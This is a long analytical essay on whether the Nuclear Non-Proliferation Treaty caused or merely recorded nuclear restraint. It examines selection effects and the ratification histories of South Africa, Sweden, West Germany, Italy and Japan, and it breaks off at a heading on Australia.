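# Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty Caused Nuclear Restraint or Merely Recorded It

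## What the treaty requires and what it would mean for it to cause restraint

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), nearly every state has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep theirs and promise not to help anyone else get one. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the treaty after China's first nuclear test, in 1964, surprised them both. Governments began signing it on 1 July 1968, it entered into force in March 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

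President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Dozens of others have the money, scientists and industry to build a bomb but have not. Some scholars think this is because the treaty changed what governments decided. Others think that most governments had already decided against the bomb for their own reasons, and that the treaty recorded those decisions.

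### What the parties promise

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has eleven articles. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet that definition. Under the treaty, every other state is a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it has built since, so India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by disarming.

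Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to "assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire such weapons, and not to seek or accept help in manufacturing them. The parties also agree to share peaceful nuclear technology (Article IV) and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (Article VI).

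Article II forbids nuclear weapons but allows much of the work needed to build one. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A country can lawfully enrich uranium or separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel for civilian purposes, as long as inspectors can account for the material. Japan has done both for years.

Article III governs that accounting. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection, on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The treaty itself contains no inspection procedures; the state and the agency negotiate them. Article III also bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for producing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state, including those that never signed the treaty, unless safeguards cover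 the material.

Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice to all other parties and the UN Security Council. The notice must state the "extraordinary events" that have endangered the party's supreme interests, but the party itself judges whether such events have occurred. The treaty sets no penalty for leaving or cheating, and it has no court. Reluctant members therefore stay for reasons other than the difficulty of leaving.

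### The membership record

The United Nations counts 191 states as having joined the treaty, according to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* counts 190, or 191 with North Korea, whose legal status under the treaty is unsettled. Four states have never joined: India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan.

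North Korea is the only party to have announced its withdrawal. It first gave notice on 12 March 1993 but suspended that notice one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it declared that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served nearly all of its three months' notice in 1993. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Iran may become the second case. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and in September the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said any decision to leave would depend on American behaviour, as reported in Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). Iran was still a member on 23 November, when its foreign ministry said it had not decided to leave, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不擴散核武器條約》締約國，尚未決定退出* (2026), though its parliament was considering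 withdrawal.

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, list nine nuclear-armed states: the five the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Possession closely matches treaty membership. India, Pakistan and Israel are three of the four states that never joined, and North Korea joined but left. None of the roughly 185 non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty has nuclear weapons.

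The same pattern would appear if the treaty had no influence and the states that wanted a bomb had declined to sign, or left when membership became inconvenient, so the pattern alone cannot show that the treaty caused restraint. The health of treaty diplomacy is also a poor guide to restraint. The review conference of spring 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, yet Horovitz and Schneider (2026), in *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, know of no American ally that has decided to build a bomb.

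### Restraint at which stage?

"Restraint" can mean several things, because states approach the bomb in stages and can stop at any of them. A state *explores* when it considers whether to have a weapons programme, *pursues* when it actively tries to build weapons, and *acquires* when it has a weapon it could deliver. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, traced these choices back to the late 1930s and found that 31 states had at least explored, 16 had launched programmes and ten had acquired weapons. (A second published summary of Bleek's paper lists 17 programmes.) The ten are today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal and joined the treaty in 1991.

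The number of states that have owned nuclear weapons is well established, but the number that have explored them is much less certain. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010) reviews work by Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt, who counted 36 states with "nuclear weapons activities" of some kind. Horovitz and Schneider put the number that have considered the bomb since 1970 at more than 20. A committee that met twice and a secret reactor can both be classed as "activity", and the number of states the treaty seems to have turned back depends a good deal on whether such a committee counts. Bleek's series also begins some thirty years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot explain all of the drop from 31 explorers to ten owners.

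Latency is the technical ability to build nuclear weapons without having done so, and it implies nothing about intent. Japan has high latency, but Horovitz and Schneider see no sign that it plans to acquire weapons. A state with almost no latency can also explore nuclear weapons, without making progress toward them.

The distinction matters because the treaty may have different effects at different stages. It might do nothing to stop a government from exploring a weapons program and still make completing one much harder. It could even raise latency, since members promise to help one another with civilian nuclear technology, while reducing the number of states that go on to build weapons. Evidence cannot show whether the treaty "worked" unless the question specifies a stage.

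### Three effects that are easy to confuse

To claim that the treaty caused restraint is to claim something about a world that nobody has seen. Its causal effect is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it, all else as it was. The second half of that comparison is the counterfactual. Suppose that 15 states would have the bomb today if nobody had written the treaty. Then it prevented six. If the number would still be nine, it prevented none, however many governments signed. We can count the nine. Nobody can count the other number, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* concedes before going on to argue that the treaty probably helped. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a think tank in Washington.)

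There is a further difficulty, which is that "without the treaty" can mean at least three things.

*The effect of ratifying* is the difference that membership makes to a single state, given that the treaty exists and every other state's choice stays the same. For Sweden, it is the difference between how Sweden would act inside the treaty and how it would act outside it. Most statistical work tries to estimate this effect, because there are members and non-members to compare. The comparison is misleading when the two groups already differed before anyone signed, a problem known as the selection effect.

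*The system-level effect* is the effect of the treaty's existence on all states, members or not, compared with a world that has no treaty. Horovitz and Schneider describe the strategic core of the bargain as states forgoing nuclear weapons in the expectation that their peers will do the same, so that none suffers a major security disadvantage. If they are right, a state benefits from its neighbours' membership as well as responding to its own. The export rule in Article III also affects states outside the treaty, because members may not sell them unsafeguarded nuclear material.

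A comparison of members with non-members can miss this effect completely. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 20 per cent of states would pursue the bomb without the treaty, and that the exporters' rule reduces this to 10 per cent among members and non-members alike. The treaty would then have halved the number of programmes, but the comparison would show no difference between the two groups.

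*The effect of the regime* includes everything governments have built around the treaty to stop proliferation: inspections, export controls, sanctions, and the policies of the states that enforce them. Much of this is not in the treaty's text. The IAEA is older than the treaty. Exporting states set up what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export controls, in response to India's 1974 test. Israel, which never joined the treaty, bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and the treaty did not require those raids, whatever they achieved.

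How much of the regime's record can be credited to the treaty depends on which parts would have existed without it. Potter says that international safeguards inspections do not depend on the treaty, and that some regional agreements on nuclear-weapon-free zones require full safeguards without mentioning it. But he finds it "extremely doubtful" that a global system as strict as the present one would have developed without the treaty. That seems reasonable, though it is a counterfactual judgement that cannot be checked by observation.

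People arguing about the NPT often treat evidence about one of these effects as evidence about another. A defender points to an inspection that exposed a secret plant and credits the treaty with everything that followed, including sanctions that particular governments chose to impose. A sceptic shows that a state decided to forgo nuclear weapons before it ratified and concludes that the treaty is useless, although the state may have been counting on its rivals to ratify too.

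### An effect or a cause

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, takes the sceptical position that the treaty is an effect of nonproliferation, not its cause. In CSIS's account of the argument, states join because they already have little or no intention of seeking the bomb. In the terms of this debate, sceptics think the treaty *screens* for states that would comply anyway rather than *constrains* its members, which would mean changing what they do. They add that a treaty with no means of enforcement will not bind a government that believes its survival is at stake.

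An essay on the history website Bunk lists six states with active weapons programmes that declined to join at first: Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. This supports the sceptics' view that the treaty screened out states that wanted weapons. Etel Solingen studied nine states in East Asia and the Middle East and found that most of those that stayed non-nuclear had made the choice before they ratified. She also notes that membership did not keep Iran, Iraq, Libya or North Korea from pursuing weapons. Jacques Hymans, who studies the psychology of leaders, says the treaty appears successful because "few state leaders have desired the things it prohibits." Potter, who reports both Solingen's and Hymans's findings, objects that they rest on a small number of cases, not all of them suited to testing whether the treaty made a difference at the margin. That objection weakens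 the sceptics' case but does not show that the treaty caused restraint.

Joseph Nye, Jim Walsh, and Andrew Coe with Jane Vaynman are among those who think the treaty changed states' decisions. CSIS describes two main ways it could have done this. First, inspections reveal what states are doing, which makes cheating riskier and lets other states respond before a weapons programme is finished. Second, membership strengthens people inside a country who benefit from compliance, such as power reactor operators, who would lose foreign fuel and equipment if their government violated the treaty. CSIS also notes that no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and that North Korea withdrew before its first nuclear test.

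CSIS's main reply to the sceptics is that if fear of detection deters a government from ever starting a programme, historians will have no programme to find. This is true, but the absence of a programme cannot count as evidence for the treaty, because a government that never wanted the bomb would not have one either. Evidence of a government's intentions before ratification might distinguish the two cases, as might a state that wanted the bomb, joined under pressure and then behaved differently.

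Both positions can be partly right. A treaty may screen most of its members and constrain a few, and if those few are technically able and undecided, the effect could be large even though a typical ratification changed nothing. Potter concludes that the NPT appears to do both. He also reports an older verdict by Lawrence Scheinman, who found that something other than the treaty could explain a state's decision in virtually every case. Scheinman still called the treaty "necessary" for nonproliferation, though not sufficient. These claims are harder to reconcile than his phrasing suggests. Even if other causes can explain nearly every decision, the treaty could have tipped some of them or shaped the setting in which governments weighed those causes. But the decisions themselves cannot show that the treaty was necessary, so that claim needs other evidence.

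Several other causes could also explain why so few states have nuclear weapons. Many governments have less need of their own because they live under a nuclear umbrella, a nuclear-armed ally's promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The superpowers pressed allies and clients to stay non-nuclear. The bomb is expensive and technically hard to build, and some states that wanted one may have been unable to build it. Others faced no threat that a bomb would have helped them meet. Solingen stresses domestic politics, arguing that coalitions that depend on foreign trade and investment have reason to avoid a weapons programme that would endanger both. Hymans argues that a decision to build the bomb requires a mixture of fear and nationalist pride that few leaders have. The treaty may also have expressed a norm against proliferation that it did not create, since the UN General Assembly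 had unanimously called for an agreement of this kind in 1961.

These explanations are not all rivals to the treaty in the same sense. Technical difficulty would have existed without it. A norm or a domestic lobby might have too, or might owe part of its strength to the treaty, in which case it is one of the ways the treaty works. Superpower pressure is the hardest to classify. Coe and Vaynman's model explains the treaty's success by collusion between Washington and Moscow, each restraining its own allies, and CSIS counts Coe and Vaynman among the treaty's defenders. But a sceptic could accept the whole model and still credit the restraint to the superpowers rather than the treaty.

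## How self-selection can make a treaty look effective

Nearly all members of the NPT have kept their promise not to acquire the bomb, and members of most other treaties have a good record too. In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, among others, found this encouraging and argued that states generally comply with little enforcement. When a state falls short, they said, the cause is usually vague wording, weak administration or upheaval at home, and seldom a decision to cheat.

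Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that compliance rates cannot support this conclusion, because governments choose which treaties to write and sign. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether music budget cuts did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either district and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra that rehearses less can switch to easier music, so her count is very little evidence about the value of rehearsals unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces.

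Downs and his co-authors call the treaty equivalent of musical difficulty *depth of cooperation*, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States can comply perfectly with a treaty that has almost no depth. SALT II, the American-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, let the two sides increase their total number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly what both had planned anyway.

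Deeper treaties also need more enforcement. In a model of two countries that both start with tariffs of 100 per cent, Downs and colleagues find that the threat of a two-period punishment can sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. So a treaty that survives without penalties may require very little.

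The NPT's text contains no penalties, but how much the treaty requires a state to change its behaviour varies by member. Bolivia had to change almost nothing, while a state with reactors, physicists and a dangerous neighbour had to give up a good deal. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for everyone, is a more extreme case of self-selection. Before it entered into force, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that none of the 40 states that owned or hosted nuclear weapons or relied on an ally's had signed it. All but three of the treaty's 79 supporters already belonged to the NPT. Even perfect compliance among those supporters would not be evidence that the newer treaty had restrained anyone.

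### Can a treaty screen and constrain at once?

To measure how much of a treaty's record comes from selection, *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) studies a treaty with more data than the NPT. Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories had restrictions in 26 per cent of yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 per cent. Beth Simmons had already controlled for economic conditions in the same data and still found signatories up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments.

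Much of the change, however, came before countries signed. Among those that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent about four years beforehand, partly because IMF officials urged members to lift restrictions before signing. Von Stein built a model to account for unmeasured reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets. In that model, signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to have restrictions in its first year of liberalisation and had almost no effect after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screens for countries already inclined to comply.

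Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that signatories select themselves but did not think this showed that treaties fail to constrain them. If breaking a treaty damages a government's reputation, a government that expects to break it will stay out. A treaty that constrains should therefore also screen, so evidence of screening is not evidence against constraint. A change in behaviour before signing could also be an effect of the treaty, because a government that intends to sign has reason to make sure first that it can comply.

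They also disputed the numbers. When they removed only the correction for selection from von Stein's model, the estimated effect rose from about 13 points to 16. Most of the gap between von Stein's estimate and Simmons's 27 must therefore come from other modelling choices, such as how to treat the passage of time. For their own estimate, they matched new signatories with non-signatories that had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and were similar in other respects. They found matches for only 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories. In the year after signing, the matched signatories were 24.2 points less likely to restrict, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

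That interval is very wide, and the method assumes that no unmeasured difference remains within the pairs, which von Stein doubted. The size of the effect is therefore unsettled even for Article VIII. Simmons and Hopkins are still right that a treaty can, in principle, both screen states and constrain them. But the IMF figures do not carry over to the NPT, because IMF officials discouraged countries from signing until they were ready to comply, whereas the NPT's sponsors pushed some doubtful states to join.

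### What a comparison of members with non-members measures

*The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter by the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, gives a formula that applies to any comparison of this kind. For the NPT it reads:

Observed difference between members and non-members = effect on members + selection bias

The effect on members is the effect of ratifying, averaged over the states that joined. Selection bias is the difference that would have existed between the two groups even if the members had stayed out. In symbols, let D be 1 for members and 0 for non-members. Let Y₁ be what a state does if it joins and Y₀ what it does if it does not, while Y is what it actually does:

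E[Y | D=1] − E[Y | D=0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D=1] + (E[Y₀ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0])

E is the average over the group named after the bar. Historians can estimate the left-hand side by counting nuclear programmes. They cannot estimate either term on the right this way, because both depend on the counterfactual.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of 100 states have no interest in the bomb and never pursue it. The other 20 are tempted, and half of those pursue it whether or not they have joined the treaty, so the treaty has no effect. If most uninterested states join and most tempted states stay out, members will still pursue the bomb at a lower rate than nonmembers, which makes the treaty look effective.

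| | Members | Non-members | All states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uninterested states | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Tempted states | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| States pursuing the bomb | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Share pursuing the bomb | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |

Non-members pursue the bomb 16 times as often as members, at 40 per cent compared with 2.5 per cent. The treaty has not stopped any programmes, so the whole difference of 37.5 percentage points is selection bias, even though 97.5 per cent of members comply.

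Self-selection can also make something helpful look harmful. Angrist and Pischke give the example of a US health survey in which people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Those who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79, which was worse than the 2.07 average for everyone else. Hospitals may well have helped these patients, but people who go to hospital tend to be ill already.

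Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is, if other governments press the most tempted states to join. Suppose that, of the same 100 states, 18 of the 20 tempted ones join under pressure, along with 62 uninterested ones. Nine of those 18 would have pursued the bomb outside the treaty, but only three do so inside it. The treaty has prevented six programmes and lowered the members' rate by 7.5 points. Of the 80 members, 3 (3.75 per cent) are pursuing the bomb, compared with 1 of the 20 non-members (5 per cent). The observed difference is only 1.25 points, because selection bias offsets the other 6.25.

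In von Stein's equations, the unmeasured factors that lead states to sign the treaty can also make them less likely to violate it, in which case a simple comparison of signers and non-signers overstates the treaty's effect. The same factors can instead make violation more likely, and the comparison then understates the effect.

### Who joined, and why

Which way the bias runs for the NPT depends on who joined. Bressler, in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguishes three types of joiner:

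- An *uninterested* state never planned to build the bomb. It joins gladly, gets access to civilian nuclear technology and carries on as before.
- A *tempted but pressed* state was planning to pursue the bomb. It joins because of pressure from allies, the offer of technology or fear of becoming an outcast, and then finds that inspections and the threat of sanctions stand in its way.
- A state *bound by an earlier government* joined under leaders who accepted the treaty. Later leaders want the bomb, but expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans to powerful countries that might try to stop them.

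A simple comparison of members with non-members overstates the treaty's effect when most members have no interest in nuclear weapons, and understates it when many members were tempted to build them but were pressed to join. It can also understate the effect when leaders join because they fear their successors might seek the weapons, since the temptation in those countries is real. American officials understood the value of binding a country in this way. In August 1974 Fred Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, was trying to persuade Secretary of State Henry Kissinger to press for ratifications. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) reports Iklé's argument that ratification "makes harder the domestic decision in some countries".

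Governments' own statements don't reliably show whether they are tempted to build nuclear weapons. A tempted government has good reason to claim it is uninterested, and rivals may suspect an uninterested one of lying. Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to address this problem by comparing treaty members with non-members that had seemed equally likely to ratify, but Bressler points out that hidden intentions could still distort the result.

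The order in which states ratified gives some indirect evidence of self-selection. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, argues that states with little to lose by complying joined on the treaty's terms alone. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco were quick to ratify. States with more to lose needed separate promises or threats from a superpower, and those with the most to lose stayed out. In Verdier's statistical analysis, a state in a long-running military rivalry was 41 per cent less likely to ratify at any given time than a similar state without one. A superpower's promise of defence raised the likelihood by 71 per cent, except under the Rio Pact, the alliance between the United States and Latin American countries. Richer and more populous states, which could more easily afford a weapons programme, ratified more slowly.

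These patterns mostly make the treaty look more effective than it was, because safe and protected states had less need of the bomb whether they joined or not. Italy, Japan and South Korea were important exceptions. O'Mahoney shows that after India's 1974 test, the United States and Canada used access to nuclear fuel and technology to push them towards ratification. A simple comparison of members and non-members probably overstates the NPT's overall effect, but it may understate the effect on the few states that had both the means to build a bomb and some interest in one.

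### The order of events in South Africa and Sweden

Another way to look for cause and effect is to compare dates. If a country gave up its weapons programme before it joined the treaty, its obligations as a member cannot have been the reason.

South Africa built six nuclear weapons while outside the treaty. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and ordered an end to the programme within months. Technicians took the weapons apart, South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991, and de Klerk revealed the arsenal to the public only in March 1993. By the time of the decision, Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the government had lost its main military reason for having a bomb. It was also about to open negotiations through which it could lose power.

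This sequence fits the sceptics' view well. De Klerk was not obeying the treaty when he gave the order. Still, he intended from early on to join, because membership offered a way out of diplomatic isolation and IAEA inspectors could check that the weapons were gone. Without a treaty to join, South Africa would have gained less by disarming. How much less is hard to say, and Verdier gives two different accounts of the country's motives, in one passage crediting American diplomacy with an important role in its disarmament and in another listing it among states that joined in the 1990s with no incentives beyond those the treaty contained or implied.

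Sweden is a harder case because scholars disagree about when its programme ended. The government gave up the weapons option in the second half of the 1960s, while diplomats were negotiating the NPT. Sweden signed the treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, but Verdier dates the programme's end to 1972. Whether Sweden stopped before or after ratifying therefore depends on whether the end is taken to be the political decision or the last of the work.

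Verdier argues that the treaty turned Sweden away from nuclear weapons. The evidence is a 1963 conversation in which Prime Minister Tage Erlander told the United States that Sweden could develop weapons "rather quickly and quite easily". Erlander said there was no desire to do so, but that the choice would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. He hoped that a great-power agreement to end tests and stop more countries from getting the bomb would "spare the Government from facing this issue". Scholars who think Sweden had already turned away point to domestic causes. Erlander's Social Democrats were divided over the bomb, and military commanders came to fear that it would take money from conventional forces.

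Erlander's remarks are weaker support for the treaty than Verdier suggests. Nobody had drafted the NPT in 1963, and the leader of an uninterested country would also have said that his country did not want a bomb. His comment about West Germany is stronger evidence, because it suggests that Swedish restraint depended partly on what another state did. West Germany later joined the treaty. If that reassured Swedish leaders, the NPT influenced Sweden even if Sweden's own ratification added nothing.

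A government that abandoned the bomb in the 1950s, before a treaty was in prospect, did not do so because of the NPT. For later decisions, the date of ratification is a poor guide to whether the treaty mattered, because governments can act in anticipation of a treaty, as Simmons and Hopkins argue. A programme ending after a country joins is also weak evidence that the treaty ended it, since a new government or alliance could have caused both.

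Stronger evidence that the treaty caused restraint would be records of leaders making their own restraint conditional on it, or a member that lost its original reason for restraint and still did not build a bomb. South Africa provides neither kind of evidence, and Sweden provides a little of the first. Governments that ratified even though they wanted to keep the nuclear option open are better cases to study.

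## Why reluctant industrial states ratified, 1968–1976

West Germany, Italy, Japan and Australia all had the industry to build a bomb, and in each country some politicians or officials wanted to keep that option. All four signed the NPT in 1969 or early 1970, but the treaty did not bind them until they ratified it. Australia took nearly three years to ratify, West Germany more than five, and Italy and Japan more than six. Some objections concerned inspections and trade secrets, so a long delay does not prove that a government wanted weapons.

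### West Germany

In 1954 West Germany promised its allies not to make nuclear weapons on its soil. The promise did not rule out making them abroad or taking a share in a European force. *Surprise Down Under* (Walsh 1997) mentions that France, West Germany and Italy announced a plan to produce nuclear weapons together. Charles de Gaulle dropped the plan soon after he took power in 1958. Many West German conservatives disliked the NPT because it would restrict such arrangements. They also expected foreign inspectors to pass industrial secrets to competitors. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, compared the NPT to the Treaty of Versailles.

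Washington had used threats to restrain West German nuclear ambitions earlier in the 1960s, but President Nixon, who took office in January 1969, did not want to use them over ratification. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, told him that it would help the Germans if the United States did not press them. O'Mahoney found in the minutes that Nixon ordered "no arm twisting" of any government. The decisive change came in Bonn, where Willy Brandt, a Social Democrat who had favoured the treaty as foreign minister, became chancellor in October 1969. His government signed it the next month.

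Ratification then had to wait for a deal on inspections. West Germany and its neighbours already had a common inspectorate, Euratom, and did not want the IAEA to duplicate its work. They signed an agreement with the IAEA in April 1973. They also objected that the treaty did not require inspections of their commercial competitors in the nuclear-weapon states. According to an internal Japanese government paper, *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1975), the United States offered in November 1972 to open its civilian plants to the IAEA if Japan and West Germany accepted equivalent inspections.

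The West German parliament approved the treaty before India's nuclear test of May 1974, so O'Mahoney rejects several historians' claim that American pressure after the test led West Germany to join. The change of government and the inspection deal explain the vote better. West Germany is also weak evidence that ratification restrained anyone, because Brandt's government was not seeking a bomb.

### India's test and the suppliers

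India made the plutonium for its test in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Five days after the test, Kissinger, by then secretary of state, ordered a review of whether the United States should press other governments to join the treaty.

At a staff meeting on 8 August 1974, Henry Kissinger's adviser Winston Lord called the treaty central to American policy, partly because it was the main existing worldwide tool against proliferation. Kissinger at first doubted that Washington could make anyone ratify. Fred Iklé, the arms control director, replied that Japan and Italy were close to a decision. The idea was that making deliveries of nuclear materials "contingent on membership" might persuade them to ratify.

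By early 1975, Canada was refusing new nuclear deals with any state that had not ratified the treaty. South Korea, which wanted a Canadian reactor, joined that April. O'Mahoney reconstructed this history from diplomatic telegrams and records of staff meetings. Earlier accounts mostly attributed the pressure to the superpowers and overlooked Canada, which had no nuclear weapons of its own.

### Italy

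The Euratom agreement of 1973 had cleared the way for Italy to ratify. India's nuclear test then gave Italian opponents a new argument, that the treaty was failing to stop the spread of the bomb. One essay collection included a call for Italy to build its own bomb, and the press argued about it for weeks. Roberto Gaja and Roberto Ducci, two of the foreign ministry's most senior officials, led the resistance to ratification. Ducci saw little risk in waiting. He noted in May 1974 that the United States still supplied states outside the treaty, and he had seen no sign that Italy's deliveries depended on ratification.

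American officials set out to change his mind. Italy had responded to the 1973 oil crisis by planning more nuclear power, and its state electricity company wanted American help to finance four new plants. In January 1975 Iklé warned an Italian diplomat that if Italy stayed out, Congress might obstruct both credit and nuclear cooperation. When the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, visited Rome in March, the Italians asked him for natural uranium. The Canadians promised only to consider the request seriously after Italy had ratified.

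Italy tried to keep its supply of nuclear fuel without joining the NPT. The Euratom agreement was to stay in force only while its members belonged to the treaty, so Italian officials asked for a waiver of that clause, which would have let Italy accept the inspections its suppliers required without promising never to build a bomb. Its partners refused, and said the agreement could not take effect until Italy and every other state concerned had joined. The request is good evidence that some Italian officials saw the promise itself as a real sacrifice, since they tried to avoid it even when they were ready to accept inspectors.

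The Italian Senate approved the treaty on 23 April 1975, and Italy, West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified it on 2 May. Prime Minister Aldo Moro told Italy's ambassador in Tokyo that the suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification". The officials Gaja and Ducci never came to support ratification, but the American ambassador in Rome thought the pressure had worked by alerting their political superiors to the consequences of delay. He may have overrated his own side's diplomacy, but Moro's explanation supports his view. Gaja also took the risk to supplies seriously. When he became ambassador to Washington that summer, he used his first meeting to make sure that the United States would not cut off Italy's enriched uranium.

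### Japan

Eisaku Sato, Japan's prime minister from 1964 to 1972, won the Nobel Peace Prize for declaring that Japan would not make nuclear weapons, possess them or allow them on its territory. Privately, he told President Johnson that Japan should have nuclear weapons if China did. In January 1969 he told the American ambassador that his principles were "nonsense", according to The Japan Times' *Peace Prize winner Sato called nonnuclear policy 'nonsense'* (2000).

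When Japan signed the treaty in February 1970, its government raised concerns about disarmament by the nuclear powers, the security of states without nuclear weapons, and equal treatment with the Euratom countries. In 1973 American officials proposed a joint statement in which Japan would promise to ratify, but the Japanese government refused. Declassified documents described in The Japan Times' *Japan refused to promise NPT passage in '73 statement with U.S* (2008) indicate that the government also had an unannounced reason for delay, which was to avoid upsetting members of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party who favoured nuclear arms.

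Meanwhile, Nixon and Kissinger had been giving Japanese leaders the opposite advice. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the President's File* (1972) records a meeting in California on 7 January 1972, at which Sato asked whether Japan should move rapidly to ratify. Nixon answered that Japan should decide for itself, and that it "might take its time, and thus keep any potential enemy concerned". He asked Sato to forget the remark, but then said that Japan's position would be stronger if possible opponents had cause to worry. O'Mahoney interprets this as encouragement to keep China uncertain about whether Japan would build a bomb. Kissinger privately confirmed the policy to Sato in June 1972 and again in February 1973, when Sato was out of office. At the second meeting, he told Sato to ignore what anyone else might say.

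Japanese opponents of the treaty made good use of this advice. In September 1974 the diplomat Masahiro Nishibori told American officials that the few politicians in the governing party who opposed ratification argued largely that Washington did not want it. He thought that even a low-key word from President Ford, who was due to visit Tokyo in November, would settle the matter. India's test had also strengthened the opponents. Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka announced in June that ratification was "under serious reconsideration", and a Japanese nuclear official reported that right-wing politicians now openly called for keeping the nuclear option. The United States had just offered reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified, and this undercut the argument that Japan needed the treaty to be sure of its fuel.

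Kissinger now reversed his advice. In his notes for Ford's visit, he welcomed Japan's intention to ratify. In February 1975 his deputy formally told the Japanese ambassador that Washington wanted ratification as soon as possible, and by September Kissinger was telling Tokyo that ratification would simplify American nuclear exports to Japan. Sato had changed his public position too. Rodman noted in a memorandum to Kissinger, *Sato's Nobel Speech*, that the former prime minister had urged ratification in his Oslo address in December 1974.

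In an internal paper of January 1975, Japanese officials argued for joining the NPT. Japan bought most of its enriched uranium from the United States, which since 1971 had been able to suspend deliveries that conflicted with US obligations under the NPT. Joining would remove that uncertainty. It would add little inspection, because IAEA inspections already covered almost all of Japan's nuclear material under older agreements.

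Some critics wanted Japan to keep its "freedom of nuclear armament". The Japanese government paper replies that this freedom was of little use in diplomacy, because Japan could not realistically build a bomb in the near future. It adds that Japan could withdraw under Article X if it ever needed nuclear weapons to survive. Officials thus recommended the treaty partly because Japan could leave it, which suggests they expected it to make a future bomb programme politically harder but not to rule one out.

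Kissinger's reversal did not bring quick results. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *The NPT Issue (Views of LDP leaders)* (1975) reports that in April 1975 the ruling party's vice-president, Etsusaburo Shiina, had heard that ratification was still a low priority for Washington. Yasuhiro Nakasone, the party's secretary-general, wanted the nuclear powers to promise not to attack states without nuclear weapons, and said ratification would depend on diplomatic efforts to secure this promise. Japan finally ratified on 8 June 1976. By then a government representative had told a parliamentary committee that suppliers' rules had tightened since India's test and would hurt the country's nuclear power industry if Japan stayed out of the treaty.

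O'Mahoney concludes that supplier pressure was crucial in both Italy and Japan, though not the only consideration: Japan, for example, was still negotiating with the IAEA over inspections. The evidence for the pressure is strong, but it is less clear how far India's test sped up ratification overall, because the test first helped the treaty's opponents in both countries, and Italy might have ratified sooner without it. But before the test, American policy was not to press any country, and Nixon and Kissinger were privately advising Japan to wait. It is hard to see what else would have changed that policy in 1974.

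### Australia

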